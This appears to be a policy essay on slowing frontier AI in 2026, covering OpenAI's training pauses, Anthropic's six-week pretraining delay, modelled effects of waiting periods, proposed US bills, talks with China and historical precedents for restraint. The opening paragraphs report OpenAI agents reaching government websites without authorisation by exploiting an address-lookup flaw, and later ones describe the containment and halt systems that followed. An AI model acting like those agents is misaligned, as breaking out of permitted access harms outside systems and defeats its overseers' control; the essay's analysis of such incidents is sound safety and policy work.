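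OpenAI paused its most capable training on 20 September, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second pause in three months. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

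OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), experimental models had reached outside services by exploiting a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the new safeguards. Frontier training has no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

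During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies be required to document why any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, is safe before continuing it. Ideally they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that such arguments can't yet be as rigorous for AI, because new abilities appear unpredictably.

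These pauses did put safety first, in the sense that OpenAI repaired its barriers before it resumed training. Eleven days may be enough to close a known hole in a network, but it isn't enough to find out why models keep looking for holes or to prevent the next generation from doing so. OpenAI also set its own condition for resuming and decided when it had met that condition.

### Anthropic's delay

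OpenAI paused after something had gone wrong, but Anthropic says it acted without any such incident. In September Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

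In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and could also erase the lead that would have allowed a careful company to wait.

A reader asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between models and would use the computing time for later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Outsiders can't easily check this, which is a good argument for another of Amodei's proposals, that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

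### Why six weeks became three days

Eli Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research. Its researchers can keep looking for better methods, with help from existing AI models, and use them when the run begins in January. Training will therefore start later but should produce a better model than it would have in November. The researchers can also keep improving existing models through later stages of training. If the two-to-three-day estimate is right, this work makes up for about 94% of the lost time.

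Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a delay can set one company well back against its rivals and still do little to slow the field. Amodei's stated reasons for the delay were security and alignment, so it should count as a success if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make real progress on both.

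Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes a legal speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how far these waits would push back two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence:

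| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | about 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also says his figures are very uncertain. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

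A simple example shows why the waits help more than the delayed training run but less than one might hope. Suppose that each new model makes research 50% faster than the last. In 60 days, researchers using the old model get done what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so they lose only 20 days. The loss recurs with each new model, and after six models it comes to about four months. (If new models arrived less than 60 days apart, the loss would be larger, because researchers would fall more than one model behind.)

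Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If delay grew in proportion to the wait after each model, gaining one year would take a wait of nearly six months each time. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car.

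Small delays may also matter less than how researchers divide their work between capability and safety. Suppose that the risk from superintelligence is 20% today, that safety research reduces it by 10% a year, and that the launch comes in three years. The risk at launch would be 14.6%. Postponing the launch by two or three days would lower that risk by about 0.01 percentage points. Slightly faster safety research, reducing the risk by 11% a year, would lower it by about 0.5 points, more than forty times as much. According to a reader of StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability to safety, which may matter more than the delay.

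### Why the companies don't simply stop

Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he thinks it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The same reader defended this position with made-up numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds superintelligence first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic drops out, the chance is 60%. If it stays in the race and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the chance of things going well is about 67%, so it should stay.

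This conclusion assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If its presence makes everyone hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than seven percentage points whoever wins, Anthropic should drop out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's efforts do lead others to race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks it also helps him raise the industry's standards. He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz and Amodei disagree about the size of the two effects, and neither estimates them. Every other company can also justify staying in the race by believing that it is the careful one.

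The United States as a whole has more room to slow down, but not much. Amodei says its leading companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Using up that whole lead would allow a delay of at most about a year. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore an agreement with China.

### Whether safety research keeps pace

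AI can also speed up safety research, and already does some of it well. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But the agents could measure all ten failures, so they could try something, check the score and try again.

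AI is much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also from August, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match or beat the best model's score about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it, so general progress in AI doesn't seem to have improved this skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

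These results support the worry that AI will speed up capability research more than safety research. Suppose AI makes all capability research five times as fast but speeds up only half of safety research by that much, because the other half depends on judgement. Ten years of capability work would then take two years, while ten years of safety work would take six, one for the half that AI speeds up and five for the rest. It therefore makes sense to slow the use of AI in capability research, as Amodei's waiting period does, even if the proposed waits are too short.

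### Laws and talks with China

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American AI legislation had largely stalled by late November. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and want to act, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

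In December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would do little about models that a company uses only for its own research, where the danger may first appear. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It comes closest to putting safety first by law, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, more than halfway through the three years in Christiano's warning.

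Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training as well as releases. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and shouldn't weaken companies' liability for harm. Lifland supports several of Amodei's proposals but expects endless arguments about which models to block, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. He still prefers giving the government this power to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products.

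Talks with China have produced less. In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The incident channel could help keep an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't slow AI development. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause would concede too much. Who is right depends largely on how China would respond to a pause, which neither man can know before the United States tries one.

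### Technologies that people held back

Scientists and governments have held back powerful technologies before. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Biologists largely complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

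OpenAI's pauses resemble the one by Berg's group, since both ended when researchers had agreed on better containment. But Berg's group had several advantages. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and there was little commercial money in them yet. Most of the researchers also depended on public grants, so the main American funder could make the safety rules a condition of its support. OpenAI has no comparable outside funder that can withhold money for its research.

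Heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of embryos in ways their descendants inherit, is a longer-lasting example. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 96 countries with relevant policies, of which 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and none explicitly permitted it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. China tightened its laws, and no wave of imitators followed.

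This restraint succeeded partly because most people had little to gain from breaking it. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have a healthy child without editing, by choosing among their embryos. Editing also needs a fertility clinic, whose doctors can lose their licences. Its effects take decades to appear, so a country that edits babies gains no quick advantage over its rivals. When He Jiankui broke the rules, he put three children at risk (the third was born later), not everyone on Earth, so the ban could survive a failure. The incentives may be changing, since an American startup called Preventive has raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

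AI has few of these features. It is worth a great deal of money, it offers military advantages, and a single breach might cause a catastrophe. But the largest training runs depend on advanced chips, which governments can control. Nielsen points out that one Dutch company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print them. The United States has pressed for limits on ASML's sales to China since 2018, and he thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up with the company. Controlling chips wouldn't stop someone from finding a method that needs very few of them, as Benson-Tilsen fears, but it would make a pause in large-scale training much easier to enforce.

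In 2025 Buterin suggested using this dependence to build an emergency brake. Each industrial AI chip would stop running unless several international bodies authorised it every week. By withholding authorisation, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. They would have to switch off all the chips or none, so no country could use the system to cripple only its rivals. Chips already in data centres lack this mechanism, so manufacturers would have to start fitting it well before anyone needed to use it.
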